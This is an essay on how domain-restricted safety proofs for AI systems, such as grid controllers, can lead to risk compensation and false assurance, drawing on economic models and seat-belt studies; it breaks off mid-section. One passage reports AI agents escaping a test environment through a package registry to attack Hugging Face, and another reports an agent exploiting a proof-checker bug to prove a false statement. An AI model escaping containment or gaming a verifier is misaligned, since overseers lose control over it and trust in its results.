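# Risk compensation and false assurance from domain-restricted safety proofs

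## What a domain-restricted safety proof guarantees and how it could raise risk

A domain-restricted safety proof is a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated safety property, given a model of the system's surroundings and a limited range of conditions. Engineers have produced such proofs for aircraft controllers and small pieces of critical software, and some AI researchers now want to rely on them for the safety of powerful AI systems. A correct proof can still leave people worse off if they respond to it by taking risks it does not cover. Economists use the term risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect (after Sam Peltzman), for cases where people take more risk because a protection has made an activity safer. Whether proofs have this effect depends on how people behave and on what a proof guarantees, which is much narrower than the everyday meaning of "proof" suggests.

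### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a design with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of the AI system's surroundings, detailed enough to predict what would happen after a given output. The specification is a formal statement of the property to be proved, such as that some quantity stays within a limit. The verifier is a program that checks the system, or each of its outputs, against the specification and issues a certificate that outsiders can audit. The certificate may prove either that the property always holds or that the probability of violating it is below some number. The AI system itself can remain a black box, because the guarantee depends on the check and not on understanding how the system works.

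The proof's guarantee is relative to a world model. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, explains that this model needs to be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true, but need not be complete. For example, a model that implies only that a temperature is below 50 degrees can be sound without giving the exact temperature.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to inspection. They propose instead that the model list a set of things a person might do, and that the verifier show that the specification holds for each of them. This works when the set is small, but if a person might do almost anything, the verifier will be able to prove few useful properties. Advocates therefore prefer to start in other domains. Ammann thinks the approach suits domains with solid science and little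 chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and suits chatbots badly. Problems that depend on what individuals do are also a poor fit, unless large numbers average out individual differences, as with household demand for electricity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the plan of a British public research programme, likewise lists grid balancing among its target uses.

A world model without people leaves out the operators, buyers and regulators who will act on the proof, so the certified number does not account for their reactions.

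### A controller for an electricity grid

Suppose an AI controller balances supply and demand on a regional power grid by sending instructions to power stations and batteries. A transmission line that carries too much current heats up and sags, and may have to disconnect, which shifts its load onto neighbouring lines. Suppose also that engineers have proved that the controller overloads a particular line with probability at most one in a million per hour, as long as demand stays within a stated range and sensor errors stay below a stated size.

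The world model here consists of the power-flow equations, the demand range and the limit on sensor error. The specification is the statement about the overload. The verification boundary separates what the proof covers from what the engineers trust without proof. The controller's instructions and their calculated effect on the power line are inside the boundary, while the line's physical condition, the communication links and the control-room staff are outside it.

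Real research comes fairly close to this. In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to decide which lines to switch off and searched for the decisions that would cut off the most supply to customers. Using a simplified version of the physics, they obtained a guaranteed lower bound on the worst case, so the true worst case may be worse. In *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, Manoharan (2026) certifies the operating point that any controller proposes. The certificate gives an upper limit, with a stated confidence, on the share of unchecked single-line failures that would overload another line. Each result ties a number to a named hazard and a model, though neither is an hourly probability like the one in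 the example.

### The arithmetic of a conditional guarantee

Let A stand for "all the assumptions of the proof hold in this hour", and let q be the probability that they do not. The proof establishes that P(harm | A) is at most e. The probability of harm then splits into two terms, in the way that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, split the risk figures in scientific reports:

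P(harm) = P(harm | A) · P(A) + P(harm | not A) · P(not A) ≤ e · (1 − q) + 1 · q ≤ e + q

The 1 is there because the proof puts no limit on harm once an assumption has failed. With e = 0.000001 and q = 0.001, the bound is 0.001001, and 99.9 per cent of it comes from the possibility that an assumption fails. Reducing e a thousandfold would barely lower the bound, whereas halving q would almost halve it.

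The actual risk may be much lower than the upper bound, depending on r, the probability of harm when the assumptions fail. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, with one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. In the grid example, the same r of one in a thousand gives a total of about two in a million per hour, only twice the proved figure. If r is close to 1, the total is about a thousand times the proved figure. r depends on things like spare capacity, protective switches and alert staff, which a confident operator might be tempted to cut.

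Someone has to judge q, because the proof supplies only e. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and they note that many flawed arguments never lead to retraction. That estimate is a weak guide to machine-checked proofs, because checking by computer removes most calculation errors. But it does little to catch the other two kinds of error that Ord and colleagues identify, which are errors in the background theory and in how a model applies that theory to the case at hand.

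The unit of time matters too. Dalrymple and colleagues give a version of this reasoning in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps will stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.001 per hour, that lower bound is 97.6 per cent for a day but only about 49 per cent for thirty days. This calculation suits storms and broken sensors, which bring a fresh chance of failure every hour. A permanent error in the model is either present from the start or not, so its probability counts only once, while e accumulates, reaching nearly 0.009 over the 8,760 hours of a year and overtaking a one-off q of 0.001. A guarantee that gives only an hourly figure does not show whether the risk accumulates or counts once. Satellite navigation has the same difficulty. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (2026) warns that a risk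 estimate derived from a model is not automatically the operational risk, and that figures for a single moment and for a whole operation need matching definitions of the event.

Residual risk, the risk that remains after the proof, is therefore the whole sum, including the chance that the assumptions are false.

### What the proof leaves open

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, distinguish an abstract guarantee, which is true of a model, from an operational one, which is true of the deployed system. An abstract guarantee carries over to the deployed system if its assumptions hold there. The survey collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control and verification of physical systems. More than half of the labels it gave them concerned modelling, and only 8.5 per cent concerned sensing and perception, although a controller can act only on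 what it senses. Assumptions about human behaviour were rare, partly because the survey excluded research on human-machine interaction.

*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) identifies four places where risk can remain once a valid safety proof exists: the program that checks the proof, the consistency of the mathematical theory behind it, the definitions that express what "safe" means, and the fit between the model and the deployed system. The paper analyzes all-or-nothing proofs, but its analysis also applies to probabilistic ones. For the grid, it is convenient to group the checker with its theory and to list use outside the domain separately, since such use is often someone's decision rather than an error in the proof.

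The specification may be wrong or too narrow. The one in the example covers only the current in one line. On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. In findings published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, an expert panel traced the blackout to a combination of factors that included oscillations and gaps in voltage control. Voltages rose fast and generators disconnected in a cascade. A correct proof about line overloads would not have ruled this out. Manoharan's theorem does not cover voltage limits either.

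A proof's model of the environment may be wrong. Kang and Kim cite OpenAI's agents, which broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The testers had treated a package registry as a channel for fetching software, but the agents could also make it send requests of its own. Kang and Kim point out that a proof about the environment as the testers modelled it would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

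Deploying a controller on a power grid can itself make a model wrong. In one of Manoharan's simulations, a controller that minimised cost replaced the usual way of dispatching power, and the share of single-line failures that would overload another line rose from 30 to 61 per cent. A certificate calibrated on the old dispatch should have kept that share to 15 per cent among the failures it left unchecked, but the share was slightly higher, at 16.6 per cent. Under heavier simulated stress on two other test networks, it reached 50 to 86 per cent. Manoharan proposes running the full calculation on a fresh random sample for every decision, which takes more computing but does not depend on past conditions.

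The proof checker may have a flaw. Kang and Kim report that in 2026 the developers of Lean, a widely used checker, fixed several bugs in the core program that accepts or rejects proofs, and that an OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove a false statement. For a grid operator, this is probably the smallest concern. Many proofs share one checker, so a repair benefits all of them, and a second, independent checker can catch what the first one misses. The fit between model and system, by contrast, has to be established again for every deployment.

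Finally, people may use the system outside the domain. Demand may exceed the stated range on a hot afternoon, or a company may install the controller on a different grid. The assumptions have then failed, so q is 1 and the bound is no longer useful. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system while it runs and handing control to a trusted backup when the data no longer fit the model. This would lower r considerably, at least for departures the monitor can detect.

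### Four routes to higher risk

These gaps can exist even if no one is careless, but the proof could also widen them by changing how people behave. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a self-driving car's record of safe miles may stop being a guide to its safety if other drivers learn to drive more aggressively around it. Their example concerns tests, not proofs, but the same doubt applies to any estimate of q made before people knew of the protection.

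One way a proof can raise risk is by making people less careful inside the domain. With automated systems, this usually takes the form of over-reliance, where people check or supervise the system less than its reliability warrants. Suppose that before the proof the line overloaded with probability ten in a million per hour in normal conditions, and that attentive staff kept r at one in a thousand. With q at 0.001, the total was about eleven in a million. A new, proved controller lowers the figure for normal conditions to one in a million and the total to two in a million. If the staff then relax and r rises to one in twenty, the total becomes 51 in a million, more than four times the original. The break-even point is an r of about one in a hundred. The offset (the share of the safety gain lost to risk compensation) is partial below that point, full at it, and more than full above it. These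 numbers are invented, and how much real people relax is an empirical question, but the example shows that a small loss of vigilance can undo a large improvement in the part that the proof covers.

A critic who commented on Ammann's reply called monitoring an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. By the arithmetic above, this is mistaken, because monitoring guards against q, which the guarantee does not affect. But a manager who needs to cut a budget could easily draw the same conclusion.

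Risk can also rise through spillover, when people take less care over hazards that the protection does not cover. Operators who consider overloads solved may run fewer voltage studies, or the company may shrink the team that does them. The proved figure remains true, but the harm comes from hazards outside the proof.

People may also use the proof to justify running the system outside the proof's domain. Li and colleagues observe that many guarantees hold only from particular starting conditions, and that later users may assume global properties nobody has demonstrated. Commercial pressure also encourages wider use. The research project *ARIA SAGEflex* describes the lack of safety guarantees as what keeps industry from adopting a family of learning methods for coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, and Manoharan writes that no operator will hand over control without evidence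 that the grid stays secure. A proof that removes this obstacle will increase exposure, meaning how much, how widely and in how many conditions a system is used. More use within the stated conditions may be the proof's purpose, but the danger comes from use at times and in places where those conditions don't hold.

The last route is safety-washing, which means presenting safety work so that a product or developer appears safer than the work shows. It works through the decisions of people who may never use the controller. A company could advertise its grid software as mathematically proven safe and obtain lighter inspection for products that have no proof. The result is false assurance, or more confidence in safety than the evidence supports. False assurance can also arise without any intent to mislead. It is disputed whether advocates of guaranteed safety themselves claim too much.

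### Responses to a true gain and to a misread one

Taking less care is not always a mistake. Grid operators keep wide margins because they have no detailed view of how close they are to a blackout. According to Dalrymple's AI Frontiers article *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Britain's National Grid spends over £3 billion a year on balancing, and operators keep fossil-fuel plants ready even when renewable power is available. If a controller makes overloads rarer, it is reasonable to run the lines closer to their limits and take part of the gain as cheaper and cleaner electricity. The risk of an overload might even return to its old level without anyone having misunderstood it. Economic models of risk compensation start from choices like this. Someone could still object on other grounds, for instance that the households who would lose power had no say.

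An operator may instead misread the guarantee, by taking one in a million per hour as the chance of a blackout or as a yearly figure, or by assuming that it holds in any weather. One way to tell this from a response to a true gain is to ask whether the operator would make the same decision after learning e, q, the hazard covered and the range of conditions. If not, the operator was responding to a misreading.

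Risk compensation and false assurance may look alike in practice, since an observer sees only thinner margins and fewer checks. How carefully operators treat hazards the proof doesn't cover is probably a better sign of which is happening. A proof about line overloads gives a well-informed operator no reason to worry less about voltage, and it frees some staff time for voltage problems, so less care about voltage suggests false assurance. This sign is not conclusive, because one precaution can guard against several hazards. An operator who gives up spare capacity after a real reduction in overload risk may knowingly accept some extra risk of another kind.

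## When theory predicts that a safety gain will be offset

A developer who fully understands a safety gain and responds to it sensibly can still end up running a higher risk than before. Economists have mostly modelled safety work in general rather than proofs, but a proof can be included in their models because it also lowers the risk of a given use.

### A developer who chooses how much risk to run

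One of the simplest models comes from the economist Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*. A single AI developer decides how far to go after other people have done some safety work. S is the amount of that work. C is capability, meaning how powerful the developer's system is and how widely the developer deploys it, so it includes what is here called exposure. Trammell sets C = 0 at the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe, and measures C by its worth to the developer, so that each extra unit brings one extra unit of benefit. The system either causes a catastrophe or does not, and the probability of survival is

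P = exp(−C/S)

More capability lowers P, the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, and more safety work raises it. The developer's payoff is zero after a catastrophe and C + k otherwise, where k is the value the developer places on life without the risky system, compared with a catastrophe. The expected payoff is therefore P(C + k).

An extra unit of capability raises the payoff by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the probability of survival by a proportion 1/S. The developer adds capability until these proportions are equal, at C = S − k. If S is no greater than k, the developer stays at C = 0 and survival is certain.

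Let k = 1. With S = 2, the developer chooses C = 1, and the probability of survival is exp(−1/2), or 0.61. Doubling S to 4 would raise it to 0.78 if the developer kept C at 1. But the developer raises C to 3, and the probability falls to exp(−3/4), or 0.47. The increase in C offsets about 178 per cent of the expected gain, so the extra safety work makes survival less likely.

Doubling S halves the proportional loss from each extra unit of capability, so the developer keeps adding capability until C + k has doubled from 2 to 4. Since k stays at 1, C triples from 1 to 3. Trammell compares safety work to an improvement in carrot farming that makes carrots cheaper. A shopper who sees carrots and potatoes as substitutes then buys more carrots and fewer potatoes. In the model, capability corresponds to the carrots and survival to the potatoes.

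The result depends on k. If k = 0, the probability of survival is 0.37 whatever the value of S, so the offset is complete. If k is negative, meaning that the developer thinks life without the system is worse than a catastrophe, safety work raises the probability of survival. If k is positive, which Trammell considers the most plausible case, safety work lowers it. A developer with a higher k takes less risk at any given S, but also has more caution to give up.

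The order of events also matters. If the developer had to choose C before any later safety work, that work would make survival more likely. In practice developers respond after a delay, and the risk is lower until they do. Trammell also leaves out the possibility that the developer does less safety work because outsiders have already done some.

### A ceiling on useful capability

Now suppose that capability, C, cannot usefully exceed 3, perhaps because going further would cost more than it brought in. With k = 1, the developer reaches this limit at S = 4. Raising S from 4 to 12 then leaves C at 3 and increases the probability of survival from 0.47 to 0.78. As safety work accumulates, survival is at first certain, then becomes less likely until S = 4, and then becomes more likely again. The probability of survival is 0.61 at S = 2 and does not return to that level until S = 6.

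Trammell thinks aviation followed this path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and fewer planes would crash in total. Once flying was common, further safety work greatly reduced the number of crashes per flight. Airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly in response, because passengers would have saved only a few minutes and a little money. Trammell expects more compensation in motor racing, where slightly more speed can decide the race.

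A power line is probably closer to aviation. An operator who trusts a new controller can run the line nearer to its limit, but customer demand for electricity is limited.

### Whether there is restraint to loosen

Safety work backfires in this model only if the developer is well below the ceiling, that is, if fear of an accident is holding it back a great deal. A commenter on Trammell's post doubted that this was true of AI. If developers are already going about as fast as they can, a safety gain won't make them go faster, and safety work is simply good. Trammell largely agreed about the AI of 2024, but he expected restraint, and with it compensation, to become more important once AI's potential benefits and risks were far larger.

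Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower capability development in September 2026. The heads of other American AI companies soon supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back work on the necessary tools. However, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed that month, does not limit their speed. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that it commits them only to safety controls and audits.

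In Gan's model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule on how much computing power they devote to research would extend this to 69 months. If every lab had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent, even with the labs still competing. The shared rule would reduce it to about 4 per cent.

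*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which a disaster would hurt every player equally, whoever caused it. The size of the disaster therefore does not affect any player's choice between waiting and deploying. Even the prospect of a huge disaster need not restrain the players, and a measure that made the disaster less severe would not make them more likely to deploy.

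The commenter's objection is therefore strong for today's frontier AI but weaker for electricity grids, where operators keep wide safety margins that they could narrow in response to a proof.

### Mistaken beliefs about a safety gain

People often attribute risk compensation to overestimating a protection. The developer in Trammell's model doesn't make this mistake, but Trammell shows that adding it can strengthen the effect, weaken it or leave it much the same. Suppose the developer always believes that outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they have. With k = 1, the probability of survival falls from 0.22 at S = 2 to 0.17 at S = 4. The developer runs a far higher risk throughout than without the mistake, but extra safety work has the same kind of effect.

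Extra safety work can lower the probability of survival much more when the developer overestimates what it achieves than when the developer underestimates it. If the developer treats S as S squared, a doubling looks like a quadrupling. When S goes from 2 to 4, the developer raises C from 3 to 15, and the probability of survival drops from 0.22 to 0.02. If the developer treats S as its square root, the same doubling lowers the probability only from 0.81 to 0.78. Trammell concludes that, other things equal, people should prefer safety work that seems less effective than it is. With proofs, people are more likely to overestimate the effect, because the word "proof" suggests certainty.

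He also recommends work that makes modest systems safer without making the most dangerous ones safer. A domain-restricted proof can do this, provided that people know where the domain ends. The developer at S = 4 and C = 3 has a 0.47 probability of survival. Suppose a proof makes any use up to C = 2 as safe as it would be with S = 12, and changes nothing beyond that point. The developer's expected payoff is 1.89 at C = 3 and 2.54 at C = 2, so the developer retreats to C = 2, and the probability of survival rises to 0.85.

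Without a ceiling on capability, a developer who thought the proof covered everything would go to C = 11, far outside the proof's domain, where the true probability of survival is 0.06. A well-informed developer can respond to the same proof by moving into its domain, but only if the domain is worth staying in. If it ended at C = 0.5, this developer would remain at C = 3 and the proof would make no difference.

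### The break-even point for a narrow proof

Most proofs deal with one hazard among several. Let f be the share of total risk that a proof removes. A share 1 − f remains, and if exposure to it grows by a fraction g, the total returns to its old level when

(1 − f)(1 + g) = 1, which gives g = f/(1 − f)

If line overloads made up a fifth of a grid's blackout risk (f = 0.2) and a proof eliminated them, exposure to the other hazards could grow by 25 per cent before it cancelled the safety gain. With f = 0.5 exposure could double, while with f = 0.05 it could grow by only about 5 per cent. f must be measured as a share of the risk from everything that can go wrong, including a failure of the proof's own assumptions. A proof that greatly reduces e in the bound e + q may therefore have an f close to zero.

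The formula holds only if new exposure is as risky as the old, and use outside a proof's domain may well be riskier. If it is m times as dangerous as existing use, the break-even growth is smaller by a factor of m. With f = 0.2 and new conditions five times as dangerous, a 5 per cent expansion cancels the gain.

This outcome becomes likely when people misjudge f. A small f alone does not make it likely, because people who know that f is small have little reason to expand. Suppose f is 0.2 and an operator expands until the risk seems to be back at its original level. If the operator knows the true value of f, exposure grows by 25 per cent and the true risk returns to that level. If the operator believes that f is 0.9, exposure grows tenfold and the true risk is 0.8 × 10, or eight times the original.

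### The climber who is certain to fall

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) go much further with the idea that safety can backfire. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, they imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall. Without it she will break a few bones, but with it she may fall far enough to die, so an onlooker should refuse to give it to her.

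Their argument about AI has four premises. First, a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen. Second, the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome. Third, safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. Fourth, people should not do what they expect to make things worse. If all four are true, people should not provide the safety measures.

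Cappelen and colleagues do not apply this to every precaution. They exempt sterile surgical instruments and aircraft maintenance checklists, which do not obviously make surgery or flying more dangerous over time. Many domain-restricted proofs seem more like the checklists than the chalk. A proof about line overloads doesn't make the next controller more powerful, although a company might build a more powerful one sooner after a run of successful proofs.

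The break-even formula also applies to the climber, with severity in place of exposure. If she will fall with or without the chalk, the chalk does not lower the probability of a fall, so f is zero and any increase in height is a loss. This result depends heavily on failure being certain. If a safety measure lowered the probability that AI ever fails from 1 to 0.6, a failure would have to become more than two-thirds worse for the measure to do net harm.

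Cappelen and colleagues defend that certainty against Optimism, their term for the view that safety can improve faster than danger grows. They argue that safety measures always depend on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable the measures can be. They add that near-perfect safety requires great precision, which random damage does not, and that if safety and danger stay evenly matched, danger will at some point get ahead by chance.

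These are reasons to expect a failure eventually, but they don't make one certain. A risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over a century. If the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and then falls by a tenth every year, the total never exceeds 10 per cent. The premise needs a lower limit on the yearly risk, and human fallibility does not establish how high that limit is. Svarc (2025) makes a related complaint in *Defending Alignment*, arguing that a later paper by Cappelen and others fails to substantiate its claim that extremely powerful AI will enter into destructive conflict with humanity. However, a failure that killed 10,000 people would not require such a conflict, so his objection applies to only part of the premise.

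People who favour Mitigation accept that failure will happen and try to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues think such measures face the same limits, and may also delay failures until AI is more powerful. But they concede that handles on the rock face might be a good idea overall, because although they would help the climber get higher, she could also grab them as she fell. A monitor with a trusted backup controller is a bit like one of these handles.

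In the paper, holism means judging safety measures by all their consequences, not only by the first failure. In one example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it is plainly right, even though the first attack then falls on the town and is larger. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but they doubt that AI is similar, partly because a small disaster might prompt people to prevent a larger one. This is hard to reconcile with their reply to those who hope to learn from failures, where they stress how slowly people and organisations apply the lessons.

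Readers raised two further objections in a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, an online forum. One pointed out that the main measure many safety advocates want is a pause, which would stop development, so the chalk analogy does not apply to it. Another observed that developers seem to be rushing ahead even without any promising safety methods. If so, withholding such methods will not hold them back.

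The argument is valid, and it identifies a real danger in safety measures that only postpone a failure. It is a weak case against safety work in general, because it applies only if failure is nearly certain and developers depend on safety work to go further.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Trammell's developer has no rivals, whereas Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance. A safety threshold, which stands for something like the state of safety research, rises at a steady speed. The firms are safe while the more advanced one is at or below the threshold. Whenever it is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race by advancing at full speed, or pace themselves by advancing together with the threshold.

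The firms race if the hazard above the threshold is low and pace if it is high. In between, either pattern can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone. One version of the model has a constant hazard, the profit figures from one of the paper's examples, and a threshold that rises at half of full speed. In this version, permanent pacing is an equilibrium only if the hazard is at least 0.5 per unit of time, and permanent racing only if it is at most 1.

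Suppose the hazard is 0.9 and both firms are pacing, so there is no risk. A safety measure then halves the hazard to 0.45. Permanent pacing is no longer an equilibrium but racing is, and if the firms race forever, disaster will eventually occur. Suppose instead that the hazard stays at 0.9 and the measure raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. The two limits fall to 0.4 and 0.8, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

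A safety gain can thus weaken or strengthen restraint. Making it less dangerous to exceed the safe level encourages firms to exceed it, and a single proof that limits the damage from an overextended system would have this effect. Firms have less reason to exceed the safe level if it rises faster, which might happen with a method that kept producing proofs for each new generation of systems.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds another reversal in a model where competitors divide their spending between safety and performance. Subsidising a competitor that is much more safety-conscious than the others typically makes a disaster less likely, but if the competitor is only somewhat more safety-conscious, the subsidy often makes things worse.

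### A weak rule for downstream companies

Safety can also fall because one company relies on a rule that binds another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer that builds an AI system and a specialist that adapts it to a particular use, such as medical screening. Both can invest in safety. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level that only the specialist has to meet.

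In the simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. Suppose they split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, safety reaches 0.50, and each earns 0.1875. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49. The developer can stop investing, because the specialist will supply the whole 0.49 for a tiny profit. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

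That loss is small, but lower minimums can cause larger ones. With any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50, the developer profits by stopping investment, and the product's safety falls to the minimum. A minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter from its original level. Below 0.375, the developer prefers to keep investing, and the rule has no effect.

In the paper's own worked case, the companies know the rule when they choose how to split the revenue. The developer takes about 88 per cent, the specialist makes no profit, and safety is again 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some weak minimum backfires however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share, and that a minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire. Rules for both companies can do much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product 1, safety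 doubles and each company earns 0.25.

This is not risk compensation in the strict sense, since nobody uses the product more dangerously. But a regulator who demanded a proof only from the company that installs a grid controller could create the same incentive for the company that developed it. The problem may be even worse than the model predicts, because the model treats safety as a single number. If the regulator required proof of only one property, the installer could comply fully while the developer did less work on hazards that the proof doesn't cover. These results bear on which company a requirement should apply to and how strict it should be, but they give no reason to avoid requirements altogether.

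### More risk and less welfare

Risk can rise without leaving people worse off. When S went from 2 to 4 in Trammell's example, the probability of survival fell from 0.61 to 0.47, but the developer's expected payoff rose from 1.21 to 1.89. The payoff could not have fallen, because the developer could have stayed at C = 1 and enjoyed the extra safety, and moved to C = 3 only because that was better still. The same holds for anyone who understands a safety gain, bears all the consequences of the decision and has no rivals. Cappelen and colleagues similarly say that checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft and deadlier crashes, but that most people think mass air travel is worth it.

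Often other people bear part of the risk. Suppose the public enjoys the same benefits as Trammell's developer but values life without the system at 5 rather than 1. The public's expected payoff is 5 at S = 1, where the developer stays at C = 0. It drops to 3.64 at S = 2 and is only slightly higher, 3.78, at S = 4, although survival is less likely there than at S = 2. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) uses the term "dangerous valley" for the situation where a system has become safe enough for its developer to deploy but not safe enough for everyone else.

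Competition can widen the gap between private and public gains further. In the two-firm example with a hazard of 0.45, racing is worth about 2 per cent more to each firm than pacing, but if the firms race, a disaster is certain to come eventually. The only harm the model counts from that disaster is the firms' own lost profits. Competition can also leave the firms worse off. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that in a large enough market firms race towards human-level AI even though reaching it has a negative expected value.

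Weighing added risk against added benefit requires a price for risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a value of life that implies a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. At that rate, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk is worth about $10. Suppose a safety proof led a grid company to run its lines closer to their limits, and this added a one-in-a-million risk of death for each customer every year. Leaving aside other losses from blackouts, each customer would still gain if their bill fell by more than $10 a year.

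Even if the increase in use that follows a proof raises risk this year, it could lower risk over a century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that once some risky technology exists, halting development still leaves risk. Further development can bring technical solutions sooner, and it can make people richer and more willing to pay for safety. The rate of development that minimises total risk is therefore usually above zero.

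### The size of a real offset

These models show that an offset above 100 per cent is possible and what would cause it. They cannot show how large any actual offset is, because that depends on details nobody has measured. Trammell chose his survival function for convenience. In a reply to a reader he considers another, P = 1 − C²/S, under which the offset is again exactly 100 per cent when k = 0. With k = 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 lowers the probability of survival from 0.85 to 0.81, which is less than a third of the fall under the original function, from 0.61 to 0.47. Trammell says he does not know whether risk compensation is a big problem for AI.

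More elaborate models have the same weakness. Gan calls the numbers in his calibration a scenario, not estimates. The 75 per cent probability of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With that figure, ending the contest for commercial leadership closes over 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If the probability is 25 per cent instead, it closes 69 per cent.

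Measuring an offset requires data on how much exposure changes after a protection is introduced and how dangerous the extra exposure is. Researchers have looked for such data in road traffic since Peltzman's 1975 study. Trammell warns that they may look too soon, because drivers need time to notice that their cars have become safer and more time to change their habits.

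## Population data on protections that cover only some hazards

Safety proofs for AI systems are too new and rare for anyone to compare accident rates before and after their introduction. Seat belts, medicine caps and flood levees have a longer record. Each protects against only some hazards, and governments count the deaths and injuries. These data show the net result of a protection across millions of people, including those who misunderstand it, but they rarely show what caused that result.

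### Peltzman's study of car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to the economics website Econlib. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without such devices. In 1975 Peltzman tested this by using past trends in road deaths, along with economic and other variables, to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. He then compared the estimate with the actual number. The result he stated most confidently was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", as quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023).

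By his figures, the rules saved some car occupants, but pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents rose. He argued that drivers want both safety and short journeys, so they drive faster when a car protects them better. Some of the added risk falls on people outside the car, who don't get the extra protection.

Other changes had to raise deaths by a fifth to cancel the gain that the engineers expected. Peltzman's "offset" includes more than risk compensation, because he also argued that people would have bought some of this safety without any rules. In that case, the rules achieved less than the engineers thought even if nobody drove differently.

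Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had counted motorcyclists among the people outside cars, so more motorcycles on the road would mean more deaths in that group however car drivers behaved. After Robertson allowed for motorcycles and dropped some variables he considered misleading, the rules appeared to have reduced deaths, with no effect on pedestrians. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the original model with richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset, but it was far smaller than the engineering gains.

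In a later study, *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, Keeler (1993) compared 2,627 US counties in 1970 and 1980 and could not detect any effect of the equipment rules on deaths. He took this as some support for Peltzman's offset hypothesis. The support is weak because the rules could have had a real benefit that was too small to detect, and Keeler had no measure of how people drove.

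In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman later called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He added that his critics accept the theory of an offsetting response and dispute only its size. That fits Crandall and Graham, but Robertson rejected the theory itself as unsupported by the data.

### Seat-belt laws from 1983 to 2019

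Laws requiring seat belt use allow a better test because American states adopted them at different times. Researchers can compare a state that has just passed a law with states that have not. A nationwide change, such as better emergency medicine, affects all of these states, so it contributes little to the difference between them.

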